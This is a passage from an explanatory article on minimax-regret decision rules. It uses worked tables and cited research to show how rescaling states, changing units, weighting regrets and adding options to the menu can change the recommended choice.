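| Low dike | none | 2 to 4 | −6 to 8 |
| Medium dike | 3 to 9 | none | 1 to 8 |
| High dike | −2 to 9 | 3 to 4 | none |

Both of the medium dike's runs lie inside the high dike's run from −2 to 9, so the medium dike has a smaller maximum regret than the high dike under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The ranking by equal-weight average can change. The high dike has the higher average on the original scores, but replacing each score x with √(x + 6) gives the medium dike an average of 2.94 and the high dike 2.91.

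The comparison with the low dike is less secure. The medium dike's run from 3 to 9 extends beyond the low dike's run from −6 to 8, so a scoring can put the low dike first, but only if it makes the step from 8 to 9 larger than the entire distance from −6 to 3. Few planners would value an extra million that highly when benefits are already 8 million, so the medium dike is a safe recommendation unless someone is prepared to defend such a scoring.

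The order of the scores constrains the ranking of the low and high dikes much less. The low dike ranks last if the step from −6 to −2 is larger than the step from 8 to 9, and otherwise the high dike does. Lowering the high dike's score from −2 to −5.5 reversed their ranking earlier because it shrank the first step to 0.5.

Decision theorists use a related test for averages, *stochastic dominance*. One distribution of scores dominates another if its probability of exceeding any given threshold is at least as high, and is higher for some threshold. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, use the known result that the dominant distribution has at least as high an average under every increasing function. When all states have equal weight, we can check for dominance by sorting each option's scores and comparing them position by position. With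 two options and two states, this agrees with the run test because minimax regret and the average then give the same ranking.

With three states, the two tests can differ. Suppose one option scores 0, 1 and 2 in the three states and another scores 1, 2 and 0. The sorted scores are identical, so the averages tie under every increasing function. But the first option's regrets are the distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, while the second's only regret is the larger distance from 0 to 2. Minimax regret therefore always ranks the first higher, even though it does worse in two of the three states. Someone who regards the states as equally likely may find this hard to accept, since both options then offer the same chances of the same outcomes. The symmetry axiom doesn't rule it out, because relabelling the states rearranges both options' scores in the same way.

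### Curving the regrets instead of the scores

Instead of transforming the scores before calculating the regrets, we could apply an increasing function to the regrets themselves, for example by squaring them so that large shortfalls count for more. This doesn't change the choice if only the maximum regret matters, because squaring keeps the regrets in the same order. In the running table, the maximum regrets of 1 and 10 become 1 and 100, so A is still the minimax-regret choice.

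Curving the scores differs from curving regret because its effect depends on where a gap lies on the scale. The logarithm made the gap from 0 to 1 larger than the gap from 10 to 20. No increasing function of regret could do that, since it would have to turn 1 into a larger number than 10. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, prove that the two procedures give the same results in all cases only if both functions are straight lines. They make this point to distinguish their method, which curves regret, from a 2007 proposal by Manski and Tetenov to curve welfare before computing regret.

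The shape of the function does matter when someone applies it to each regret before averaging. Suppose the decision-maker in the running table picks A with probability p and squares each regret before averaging over the random choice. The average squared regret is p in state 1 and 100(1 − p) in state 2. The larger of these two values is smallest when p is 100/101, or about 99%, compared with 91% without squaring. If the decision-maker averages first and then squares, the best p is still 91%.

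Kitagawa and colleagues study a planner who decides what share of a population to treat after seeing trial results. They average squared regret over the results the trial could have produced, then look for the rule that makes the largest such average across possible treatment effects as small as possible. Expected squared regret equals the square of mean regret plus the variance of regret, so it penalises a rule whose regret varies a lot from sample to sample.

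In one example, the treatment has an average benefit of 1, and the planner sees a single measurement of it with a standard deviation of 1. One rule treats everyone if the measurement is positive and nobody otherwise, so it has a 16% chance of a regret of 1, the largest possible. A graduated rule instead treats a share of the population that rises smoothly with the measurement.

| | All-or-nothing rule | Graduated rule |
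|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.159 | 0.208 |
| Standard deviation of regret | 0.365 | 0.265 |
| Mean squared regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |

The all-or-nothing rule has the lower mean regret, but the graduated rule has the lower mean squared regret. The graduated rule is also less sensitive to single observations. If a trial has 100 successes and 99 failures, the graduated rule treats 54% of the population and the all-or-nothing rule treats everyone. If one of those successes had been a failure, the graduated rule would treat 46% and the all-or-nothing rule would treat nobody.

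Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, under mean squared regret, some graduated rule outperforms any all-or-nothing rule whose decision depends on the sample. Suppose the planner moves a tiny share of the population to the treatment that the all-or-nothing rule rejected. If the rule was right, regret rises slightly from zero, so squared regret barely increases. If the rule was wrong, regret falls slightly from a positive level, and squared regret falls by much more. For a small enough share, the expected decrease in squared regret is larger than the expected increase. The same argument works for any smooth increasing function of regret that is flat at zero, but not for regret itself, because its slope is the same everywhere.

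Averaging over groups of people has a similar effect. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2025), in *Leave No One Undermined*, consider a German mentoring programme that helped adolescents of low socioeconomic status but harmed those of higher status. They imagine a planner who can't select participants by status and must decide what share of all the adolescents to enrol. The planner raises each group's regret to some power and minimises the average:

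| Power | Best share to enrol | Regret of low-status group | Regret of higher-status group | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

As the power increases, the larger of the two regrets accounts for more of the average. In the limit, only the larger one matters, so the planner is using minimax regret with groups in place of states. With these rounded figures, the best share approaches about 75%, where both groups have a regret of about 0.17.

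Economists also use curved regrets to describe how people actually choose. In the version of regret theory that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan study, a person comparing two gambles applies an increasing function g to the differences in utility and weights the results by their probabilities. If g is a straight line, the theory reduces to expected utility. In the running table, B has the higher expected utility when state 2 has a probability of 1/20, since B's weighted advantage is 0.95 and A's is 0.5. If g squares the advantages before weighting, A's weighted advantage becomes 5 while B's remains 0.95, so the person chooses A.

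Regret theory can accommodate some choices that expected utility can't. In Maurice Allais's well-known puzzle, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function produces both choices under expected utility. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that regret theory can produce them only if one large difference in utility counts for more than the same difference split into two parts, as it does when g squares the differences.

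Applying a nonlinear function to the regrets before averaging can also make the choice depend on the units of the scores. This doesn't happen with squaring or other powers, since doubling every score just multiplies all the squared regrets by four, but it can happen with other functions. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan favour the hyperbolic sine function g(x) = sinh(x/β) because it rules out cyclical preferences between independent gambles. In the running table, with β = 5 and a probability of 1/20 for state 2, B's advantage has a weighted value of 0.191 and A's has 0.181, so the person chooses B. Doubling every score raises these values to 0.390 and 1.364, and the person switches to A. Doubling β as well would restore the original choice.

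## Changing the scale of one state but not another

A curve applied to every state alike can reverse a minimax-regret choice. A straight-line change can do the same if it applies to only one state. Suppose an analyst multiplies the scores in state 1 of the running table by 20 and leaves state 2 alone:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
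| A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret now picks B instead of A, and a decision-maker who can randomise chooses A with probability 1/3, down from 10/11.

We call the multiplier for a state its *state factor*, written k(s). It multiplies every regret in that state, so A's maximum regret goes from 1 to k(1) and B's from 10 to 10·k(2). B has the smaller maximum regret whenever k(1) is more than ten times k(2), so the choice between A and B depends only on the ratio of the factors.

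Such a change can happen unintentionally. One team might score the outcomes in state 1 and another those in state 2, with each team stretching its scores to run from 0 to 100. A would then score 0 in state 1 and 100 in state 2, B would score 100 and 0, and the options would tie. Each team would have described its own state correctly, but 100 points would represent 1 original unit in state 1 and 10 in state 2.

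State factors can reverse every ranking that a common curve can, and some others. If an option scores lower than its rival in even one state, a large enough factor for that state will give that option the larger maximum regret. So the ranking of two options stays the same under every choice of factors only if one option is at least as good as the other in every state.

In Doss-Gollin's dike example, no order-preserving transformation of all the scores could make minimax regret rank the high dike above the medium one. But if a planner multiplies only the scores for a high rise in sea level by k, minimax regret picks the low dike when k is below 3/7 (about 0.43), the medium dike when k is between 3/7 and 11/7 (about 1.57), and the high dike when k is above 11/7.

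### Factors as weights

A state factor multiplies every regret in its state, so it changes how much a shortfall there counts relative to shortfalls in other states. In the table above, a shortfall of 1 original unit in state 1 counts as much as a shortfall of 20 in state 2.

Some researchers set this rate on purpose. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) considers a policy whose true effect is unknown, so the states are the possible effects. The regret from rejecting a beneficial policy is the lost benefit, while the regret from adopting a harmful one is K times the harm. Setting K = 1 gives ordinary minimax regret.

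Common practice implies a surprisingly large K. Suppose the evidence is a single normally distributed estimate with a known standard error. With K = 1, minimax regret adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive. A one-sided 5% significance test adopts it only if the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Under that test, the largest expected regret is 0.84 standard errors from rejecting a good policy and 0.0082 standard errors, before multiplying by K, from adopting a bad one. Minimax regret requires the two to be equal after that multiplication, which happens when K is about 102. For a 1% test, K is about 970. Someone who defends the 5% test on minimax-regret grounds therefore has to count a unit of harm about a hundred times as heavily as a unit of lost benefit.

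Under expected utility, adjusting the probabilities can cancel the effect of multiplying one state's scores by a constant. With equal probabilities, multiplying the scores in state 1 by 20 changes the averages from 10 for A and 5.5 for B to 10 and 15, so the choice switches to B. Dividing the probability of state 1 by 20 and rescaling both probabilities to sum to one gives 1/21 and 20/21. The expected scores are then 19.0 for A and 10.5 for B, which restores the original ratio and the choice of A. In general, if the scores in each state s are multiplied by k(s), making the new probabilities proportional to p(s)/k(s) cancels the factors. Someone who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether a state has a high probability or a large scale, a problem economists discuss as state-dependent utility.

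Plain minimax regret has no probabilities that could be adjusted to cancel the change in scale. Whoever sets the scale for each scenario can therefore influence the choice as much as someone who sets its probability. This weakens one of the rule's practical attractions. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* explains that public bodies like minimax regret because it gives them a clear procedure without probabilities, which protects them from any suggestion of favouritism.

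### Weighted regret

Unequal weights would break the tie in Savage's bet on the internal combustion engine, where taking and declining the bet have the same maximum regret even though obsolescence seemed very unlikely. If the obsolescence state has a weight of 0.1, the maximum regret of declining a 1-unit bet falls to 0.1, while that of taking it stays at 1.

In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) turn this idea into a general rule. The decision-maker lists the probability distributions that might be correct and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. For each option, the decision-maker calculates the expected regret under each distribution, multiplies it by that distribution's weight and takes the largest result, then chooses the option with the smallest such result.

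If each distribution makes one state certain, the weights are state factors. In the running table, weights of 1 and 0.05 give A a maximum weighted regret of 1 and B a maximum of 0.5, so B is chosen. Factors of 20 and 1 lead to the same choice, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect which option is chosen.

Halpern and Leung's main example is a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which is too many for the client. The robot can continue, go back for a new batch, or stop and check. Continuing scores 10,000 if one cupcake is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Checking scores 5,001 and −4,999 in the same two cases, and going back scores 0 in both.

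With equal weights, the robot checks. Suppose a passer-by then tells it that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by the corresponding probability and rescale so that the larger weight is 1. The weights become 1 and about 0.39:

| | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken | Maximum, equal weights | Maximum, new weights |
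|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,855 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot now continues. It would have done so after only 74 intact cupcakes, because continuing beats checking once the second weight falls below 0.4999. After 991 intact cupcakes that weight is zero, and the rule is the same as maximising expected utility with one cupcake broken. Evidence can therefore set the later weights, but someone must first choose the initial ones.

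In *Study of advanced modelling for network planning under uncertainty*, a report for the operator of Britain's electricity grid, Mancarella, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues (2020) propose a similar method, which multiplies the regret in each scenario by a probability weight. They found no system operator that weighted its scenarios this way. They also argue that the unweighted rule implicitly gives every scenario equal probability.

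Leaving the regrets alone gives every state a factor of 1, but factors of 1 on one set of scores can be factors of 20 and 1 on another. The weights also don't behave like probabilities. If each state in the running table has a weight of 1/2, A has a maximum weighted regret of 0.5 and B has 5, so minimax regret chooses A. If state 2 is then split into eleven identical sub-states that share its weight equally, as they would share a probability, each gets 1/22. B's maximum falls to 10/22, or about 0.45, while A's stays at 0.5, so the choice switches to B. If each sub-state instead keeps the full weight of 1/2, splitting the state has no effect.

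The grid operator, now called NESO, tried out weighted regret in one annual review and announced in its 2021/22 methodology that it would keep using the method to help a committee discuss marginal projects. In *CSNP*, a later report for the same body, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) recommend instead calculating expected costs under a wide range of scenario probabilities. In their first worked example, the same package of five grid upgrades was cheapest for 99.4% of the probabilities they tried. Multiplying all of one scenario's costs by a constant affects the ranking of expected costs in the same way as changing that scenario's probability, so varying the probabilities also tests what would happen if one scenario's costs were on a different scale. The unweighted regret calculation picked the same package but did not show whether the choice would survive such changes.

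### States whose outcomes do not overlap

Of the axioms that together characterize minimax regret, symmetry is the one that requires the same scaling factor in every state. Suppose one option scores 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while another scores 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Swapping the state labels turns each option into the other, so symmetry requires a tie. A factor of 20 for state 1 alone would break the tie, because the first option's maximum regret would be 20 and the second's would be 1.

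This argument fails if the two states have no scores in common. Puppe and Schlag give the example of a firm whose worst result in a boom may be better than its best result in a recession. They apply this to the running table by supposing that the only possible scores are 0 and 1 in state 1, and 10, 20 and 25 in state 2. An option that scores 10 and 25 then can't have a counterpart that scores 25 and 10, because neither 10 nor 25 can occur in state 1. Symmetry still allows relabelling among several recession states or among several boom states, but not between a recession and a boom.

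The axioms then no longer single out minimax regret. A rule can ignore the bad states, or ignore the good ones, and still satisfy all eight. In the running table, ignoring state 1 leads to A and ignoring state 2 leads to B. A rule can also apply any positive factors to the two kinds of state, because this doesn't conflict with the other seven axioms.

Puppe and Schlag derive all the utilities from one person's preferences over lotteries, so the step from 10 to 20 is ten times as large as the step from 0 to 1. Minimax regret also treats a shortfall in a recession as being as important as an equally large shortfall in a boom, but the axioms give no reason to do so.

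To restore the result, Puppe and Schlag require the best possible outcome in each state to be strictly better than the worst possible outcome in every other state. Sharing a single score isn't enough, because the states' score ranges then overlap only at a point. For example, if the possible scores are 0 and 1 in state 1, and 1 and 20 in state 2, one option could score 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, while another scores 1 in both. Minimax regret picks the first option because its maximum regret is 1, compared with 19 for the second, but the axioms also permit a rule that picks the second.

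Any wider overlap will do, however narrow. Suppose a score of 11 is also possible in state 1 of the running table, so that both states can produce results between 10 and 11. Let the choice count with probability 1/20, and otherwise give the decision-maker a lottery worth 10.8 in state 1 or an outcome worth 10 in state 2:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.26 | 10.5 |
| B | 10.31 | 10 |

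All four scores now lie in the shared range, so we can use symmetry to compare the states. By the independence axiom, the ranking must be the same as in the original table. A's maximum regret is 0.05 and B's is 0.5, which is still ten times as large.

Puppe and Schlag expect overlap to be common where people have an outside option that doesn't depend on the state, or can insure themselves across states. Compensation could play a similar role. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) suggests interpreting maximum regret as the largest bill a government could face if it had to compensate people for wrong decisions. Regret in a recession and regret in a boom would then both be measured in money. But he concedes that such compensation may not be possible, for example because no sum of money can express the loss. Even when money can express it, someone still has to decide whether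 a euro matters equally in both states.

### From euros to cents

A state can also represent what somebody might want, and a seemingly harmless change of units may then alter the state factors. Wilson (2023), in *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling of the Objectives*, considers a system that recommends one of two products without knowing exactly how its user weighs reputation against profit. The profitable product scores 20 for reputation and earns 2 euros per unit, while the reputable one scores 44 and earns 1 euro.

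Each state is a pair of weights, w₁ for reputation and w₂ for profit, which must sum to one. A product's overall score is its weighted average. The user has said only that a product with 20 points and 2 euros is at least as good as one with 24 points and 1 euro. This means that

20w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 24w₁ + w₂, or equivalently w₂ ≥ 4w₁

So four points of reputation are worth at most one euro. The possible weights run from (0, 1), where only profit matters, to (1/5, 4/5), where four points are worth exactly one euro. We only need to check these two extremes, because each product's maximum regret occurs at one of them.

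If the system measures profit in cents, the products become (20, 200) and (44, 100), and the user's answer becomes 100w₂ ≥ 4w₁. The first extreme is still (0, 1), but the second becomes (25/26, 1/26), since four points are now worth 100 units of profit. The choice reverses:

| | Score if only profit matters | Score if four points are worth a euro | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable product, in euros | 2 | 5.6 | 4 |
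| Reputable product, in euros | 1 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Profitable product, in cents | 200 | 26.9 | 19.2 |
| Reputable product, in cents | 100 | 46.2 | 100 |

The user's opinions and the products are the same in both cases, but the scale of each state has changed. Switching to cents multiplied the scores in the first column by 100 and those in the second by about 4.8, so regret in the first column now counts about 21 times as much relative to regret in the second as it did before. Any increase in this ratio by a factor of more than 4 reverses the choice.

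The requirement that the weights sum to one causes this. Dividing the weight on profit by 100 would allow for the change of units. The two extremes would become (0, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.008), which give exactly the original scores. For example, the profitable product scores 200 × 0.01 = 2 in the first state, and 20 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.008 = 5.6 in the second. But the new weights sum to 0.01 and 0.208. Dividing each set by its total, so that it sums to one again, multiplies the scores by 100 and about 4.8. Wilson proves that every change of units likewise divides the regret at each extreme by a number that depends on the weights there, so it acts as a set of state factors.

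The weights need some limit because the user's answer fixes only their ratio, and if they could be any size, so could the regrets. Wilson tries replacing the requirement with a cap of 1 on each weight. The maximum regrets are then 5 and 1 in euros and 20 and 100 in cents, so the choice still reverses.

We can also express every regret in money by fixing the weight on a euro at 1. The profitable product then has a maximum regret of 5 euros (500 cents) and the reputable one 1 euro (100 cents), so the choice no longer depends on the unit of money. But it does depend on measuring regret in money. If we measure it in reputation points instead, the reputable product's regret has no upper limit, because no number of points would make up for a lost euro to a user who cares only about profit.

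In this example, the choice switches from the reputable product to the profitable one when the unit of profit falls below 1/16 of a euro, or 6.25 cents. With a unit of a hundredth of a cent, the reputable product's maximum regret is 10,000 and the profitable product's is about 20, and smaller units increase this ratio without limit. However large the unit, though, the profitable product's maximum regret is never more than five times the reputable product's.

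Wilson also gives a bound that depends on how much the system knows about the user. Each objective has a largest and a smallest possible weight, and dividing the first by the second gives a quotient. Rescaling can change the ratio between two options' maximum regrets by at most a factor of the largest of these quotients. In the example the bound is infinite, because the weight on reputation could be zero. If one more question to the user established that a point of reputation is worth at least about 3 cents, its smallest weight would be 0.03 with profit in euros. The maximum regrets would then be 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16. The weight on reputation would lie between 0.03 and 0.2, so rescaling could change that ratio by a factor of at most 6.7. The ratio would stay above 2, so the reputable product would remain the choice in any units.

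A common alternative is to standardise each objective, for instance by setting the range between its highest and lowest values to 1. Wilson warns that this involves many arbitrary decisions, such as which products to include. With only the two products above, standardising gives maximum regrets of 0.71 for the profitable one and 1 for the reputable one, so the profitable one is chosen. Suppose a third product has 20 points of reputation and loses 3 euros per unit. Nobody would choose it, but including it widens the range of profits from 1 euro to 5 euros. The maximum regrets become 0.45 for the profitable product and 0.2 for the reputable one, so the reputable one is chosen. Under plain minimax regret, the third product would not affect the other two products' regrets, because it is not the best product in any state.

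Wilson proposes choosing a range of reasonable scales and calculating the highest and lowest maximum regret each option could have within it. If the unit of profit can be anything from 10 cents to a euro, the reputable product has the smaller maximum regret at every unit in that range. If the unit can be as small as 5 cents, the recommendation depends on the unit, and the system should ask the user another question before recommending either product. This difficulty is specific to regret measured as a difference. According to *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016), regret measured as a fraction of the best available score doesn't change when an objective is rescaled.

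## Versions of regret that do not depend on units

*Relative regret* is an option's regret in a state divided by the best score in that state. If an analyst multiplies every score in the state by a factor k(s), the regret and the best score are both multiplied by k(s), so relative regret stays the same. The option with the smallest maximum relative regret therefore stays the same too, even if k(s) differs between states. Adding a constant to every score in a state can change the choice, because the constant cancels in the regret but not in the best score.

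In the running table, A scores 0 and 20 in the two states and B scores 1 and 10:

| | Relative regret in state 1 | Relative regret in state 2 | Maximum | Maximum after adding 100 to every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/1 = 100% | 0% | 100% | 1/101 = 1.0% |
| B | 0% | 10/20 = 50% | 50% | 10/120 = 8.3% |

The rule picks B on the original scores and A after the addition, while plain minimax regret picks A both times.

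If a constant c is added to every score, the maximum relative regrets of A and B are 1/(1 + c) and 10/(20 + c), and the choice switches from B to A when c passes 10/9. A and B also tied at γ = 10/9 under the utility function ln(1 + x/γ). Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so relative regret on the scores x + c ranks options exactly as plain regret does on ln(x + c). Choosing where zero lies on the scale therefore has the same effect as choosing how sharply a logarithmic curve bends. If zero lies very far below all the scores, every state has nearly the same divisor, and the ranking matches that of plain regret, apart from near-ties.

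### Where to put the zero

Weber (2022), in *Relatively robust decisions*, argues for relative regret and gives a table in which three rules pick three different options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst score | Maximum regret | Maximum relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 88 | 92% |
| Option 2 | 7 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 64 | 67% |
| Option 3 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 92% |

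Maximin picks option 1, minimax regret picks option 3 and relative regret picks option 2. Option 2 is never the best choice, but it guarantees at least a third of the best available score in every state, while each of the others guarantees only a twelfth. Computer scientists call such a guaranteed fraction a *competitive ratio* and use it to judge algorithms. *Relative Minimax* (Terlizzese, 2008) derives the relative-regret rule from axioms and describes it as "appealingly unit free". The rule's choice still depends on where zero is set, and adding 100 to every score in Weber's table would make it pick option 3.

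Relative regret can be meaningless when the zero point is badly placed. In Savage's ladder example, replacing the ladder scores −1 in both states, while using it scores 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The best score in the defective state is −1, so using the ladder there has a relative regret of 9/(−1) = −9, which is lower than the best action's regret of 0. Replacing a sound ladder has a relative regret of 2, so minimizing the maximum relative regret favors using the ladder. Adding 10 to every score, so that the injury scores 0, reverses this choice, because replacing then has a maximum relative regret of 2/11 and using has one of 1.

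Weber sets zero at the value of an outside option and considers only options that never score below it. Another way to avoid negative numbers is to set zero at the lowest score in the table, but then a poor option can affect the choice between better ones. Suppose someone adds an option to the running table that scores −10 and 15. With the zero moved down to −10, A's maximum relative regret is 1/11 and B's is 10/30, so the choice switches from B to A, even though the new option is worse than A in both states. Under Weber's approach, the new option is inadmissible and the zero doesn't move.

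Even with a well-chosen zero, relative regret does not account for how much is at stake in each state. If B scored 0.001 instead of 1 in state 1, A's relative regret there would still be 100%, and the rule would choose B, losing 10 units in state 2 to gain 0.001 units in state 1. This is a serious defect if the scores in the two states share a scale, but not if separate teams scored the states in their own units, because then the relative stakes were never known.

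### Dividing by the range

To remove the dependence on zero as well, an analyst can divide by the distance between the best and worst scores in the state:

range-normalised regret = (best score − own score) / (best score − worst score)

Regret can be made independent of units by dividing it, in each state, by the gap between the best and worst scores in that state. Adding a constant to every score in a state doesn't change this ratio, because the constant cancels in both differences. Multiplying every score in the state by a positive factor doesn't change it either, because the factor cancels in the ratio. The best option in a state always gets 0 and the worst gets 1. If all options score the same in a state, we set the regret there to 0. The two scoring teams made the same adjustment when each stretched its scores to run from 0 to 100.

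The two options tied, as any two options do under this rule when they are the only ones on the menu, unless one is at least as good as the other in every state. Otherwise, each option is the worse of the two, and therefore the worst available, in at least one state, so both have a maximum of 1. The rule therefore can't rank a loss of 1 unit in state 1 against a loss of 10 units in state 2.

No other formula would do better in a table with two states. If a rule's ranking stays the same when we add a constant to all the scores in a state or multiply them by a positive factor, we can convert the scores in each state to 0 and 1. A then scores 0 and 1, and B scores 1 and 0, so any such rule that treats states symmetrically has to rate A and B equal.

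A third option can break the tie, but the winner then depends on which option it is. Here are the maximum range-normalised regrets of A and B when the menu also includes an option worse than both of them in both states:

| | A and B only | Adding (−9, 5) | Adding (−1, −80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Choice | Tie | A | B |

The first added option scores so badly in state 1 that it widens the range of scores there from 1 to 10, which makes A's shortfall of 1 small relative to that range. The second widens the range in state 2 from 10 to 100, which does the same to B's shortfall.

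Adding an inferior option sometimes changes people's choices too, which psychologists call the decoy effect. In an experiment that *Maximin Safety* describes, 36% of 106 people preferred a Cross pen to $6 in cash. When another 115 people could also choose an ugly pen, 46% took the Cross pen and 2% took the ugly one. The same paper imagines a camera shop selling a travel camera that scores 4 on a safari and 4 at the World Cup, and a sports camera that scores 2 and 6. To steer customers towards the travel camera, the shop adds an obsolete one that scores 3 and 3. Plain regret rates the first two cameras equal with or without the decoy. Range-normalised regret rates them equal only without it. With the decoy, the travel camera has a maximum regret of 0.67 and the sports camera has 1, so the rule favours the travel camera. It is hard to defend recommending this rule to shoppers, even though it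 may describe their behaviour fairly.

A symmetric rule that ignores both constants and factors, and so does not depend on units at all, must either let its ranking change with the menu or sometimes fail to prefer an option that is better in every state. Suppose the ranking of any two options did not depend on what else was available. Let A⁺ score 0.5 in state 1 and 30 in state 2, so that it beats A in both states. B is better than A and A⁺ in state 1 and worse than both in state 2, so by the argument above it ties with each of them. If ties carry over, A must then tie with A⁺, even though A⁺ is better in both states.

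### Chernoff's objection

Plain minimax regret also depends on the menu but, as we saw, only through options that are the sole best in some state. Neither (−9, 5) nor (−1, −80) makes any difference. An option that scores 15 and 0 does:

| | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| New option | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Adding the new option changes the choice from A to B, even though the new option ranks last. As Manski notes, Herman Chernoff argued against minimax regret in 1954 because it violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the rest. If A is better than B, it is difficult to see how adding an option that ranks below both could make B better.

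Comparing options two at a time can also produce a cycle. We saw in a table with three states that an option scoring (0, 1, 2) beats one scoring (1, 2, 0). By the same reasoning, (1, 2, 0) beats (2, 0, 1), and (2, 0, 1) beats (0, 1, 2). Someone who swapped whenever a pairwise comparison favoured it would never stop swapping. When all three options are on the menu, each has a maximum regret of 2, so they tie.

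In practice, firms competing for a public project could also game the procedure, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* warns. The firm behind B could submit (15, 0) as a second bid that it expects to lose. Under range-normalised regret this tactic can work even if the second bid is worthless, whereas under plain regret that bid must be the best available in some scenario.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that regret is by definition a comparison with what was available. When the most anyone could get in state 1 was 1, choosing A meant giving up very little there. Once 15 is possible, a choice can give up much more in state 1, so it makes sense to pay more attention to that state. On this view, the new option is relevant even if nobody picks it.

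The reply explains why the regrets change, but it doesn't fully answer Chernoff's objection. A's new regret is 15, but B's regret in the same state is 14. Choosing B instead of A still gains only 1 unit in state 1 and loses 10 in state 2. The reply is more convincing for a planner who will later have to answer for how far the result fell short of the best possible. For someone who only wants a good outcome, the distance to an option they have already rejected seems irrelevant.

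The same paper proposes other benchmarks for decision-makers who will face that kind of comparison, such as the mean or median result of all the options, but these don't avoid the problem. If we subtract each option's score from the mean in its column and minimise the largest difference, A still wins in the original running table. Adding the inferior option (−1, −80) lowers the means to 0 and about −16.7. A's largest difference is then 0 and B's is −1, so B wins. Measuring from the best score at least prevents an inferior option like this from changing the choice.

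Dependence on the menu does not necessarily worsen average results. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* reports a simulation with three options and two equally likely scenarios, in which every cost is a random number between 0 and 1. Minimax regret gives an average cost of 0.3286. Choosing the option with the lowest worst cost, a rule that never depends on the menu in this way, gives 0.3429. Choosing the option with the smallest mean cost gives 0.325, the lowest average any rule could achieve here. However, equally likely scenarios favour averaging, and the simulation did not include anyone manipulating the bids.

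### Wilson's denominators

In *Scale-Invariant Variations of Max Regret*, Wilson (2024) divides regret by a scaling quantity so that switching from euros to cents does not change which product a system recommends. This quantity depends on the menu and on the weights given to reputation and profit, but is the same for every option. Doubling all the weights doubles both the regret and the divisor, so the weights need not sum to one.

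A year later, Wilson, in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, compared four such divisors:

- *Mean regret* is the average regret of all the options on the menu.
- *Largest regret* is the best score minus the worst, so dividing by it gives range-normalised regret.
- *Best minus floor* is the best score minus the score of an imaginary option, the floor, that has the lowest value found on each objective.
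- *Ceiling minus floor* replaces the best score with that of another imaginary option, the ceiling, that has the highest value found on each objective.

In the running table each state has a single score per option, so the floor is just the worst score and the ceiling the best. The last three divisors are then the same. They differ when a state mixes several objectives. For the two products in Wilson's earlier example (20 points of reputation and 2 euros against 44 points and 1 euro), the maximum regrets after division are:

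| Divisor | Profitable product | Reputable product |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 2 | 2 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus floor | 0.83 | 1 |
| Ceiling minus floor | 0.71 | 1 |

These figures are the same in euros and in cents. The first two divisors produce the usual tie between two options. The floor breaks the tie because an imaginary product with 20 points and 1 euro is worse than both real products whenever both objectives count, so the profitable product never has the lowest score.

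Wilson then asks whether a change that seems to favour an option could make its relative regret worse. There are three such changes to consider within a single state: the option itself might improve, a competitor might get worse without affecting the best score, or the best option might get worse while remaining the best.

Relative regret never rises after any of these changes if the divisor is the largest regret or the best score minus the floor. Dividing by the mean regret passes the first two tests but can fail the third. Suppose three options score 10, 8 and 0 in some state. The last option's regret is 10 and the mean regret is 4, so its ratio is 2.5. If the best score drops to 9, the last option's regret falls to 9, but the mean falls to 3.33 and the ratio rises to 2.7. The ratios always average 1, so they can't all fall together. Wilson shows that the ratio can rise only for an option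 that does worse than average, meaning one whose ratio is above 1. Among continuous ways of combining the regrets into a divisor, only the largest regret, or a multiple of it, passes the third test in full.

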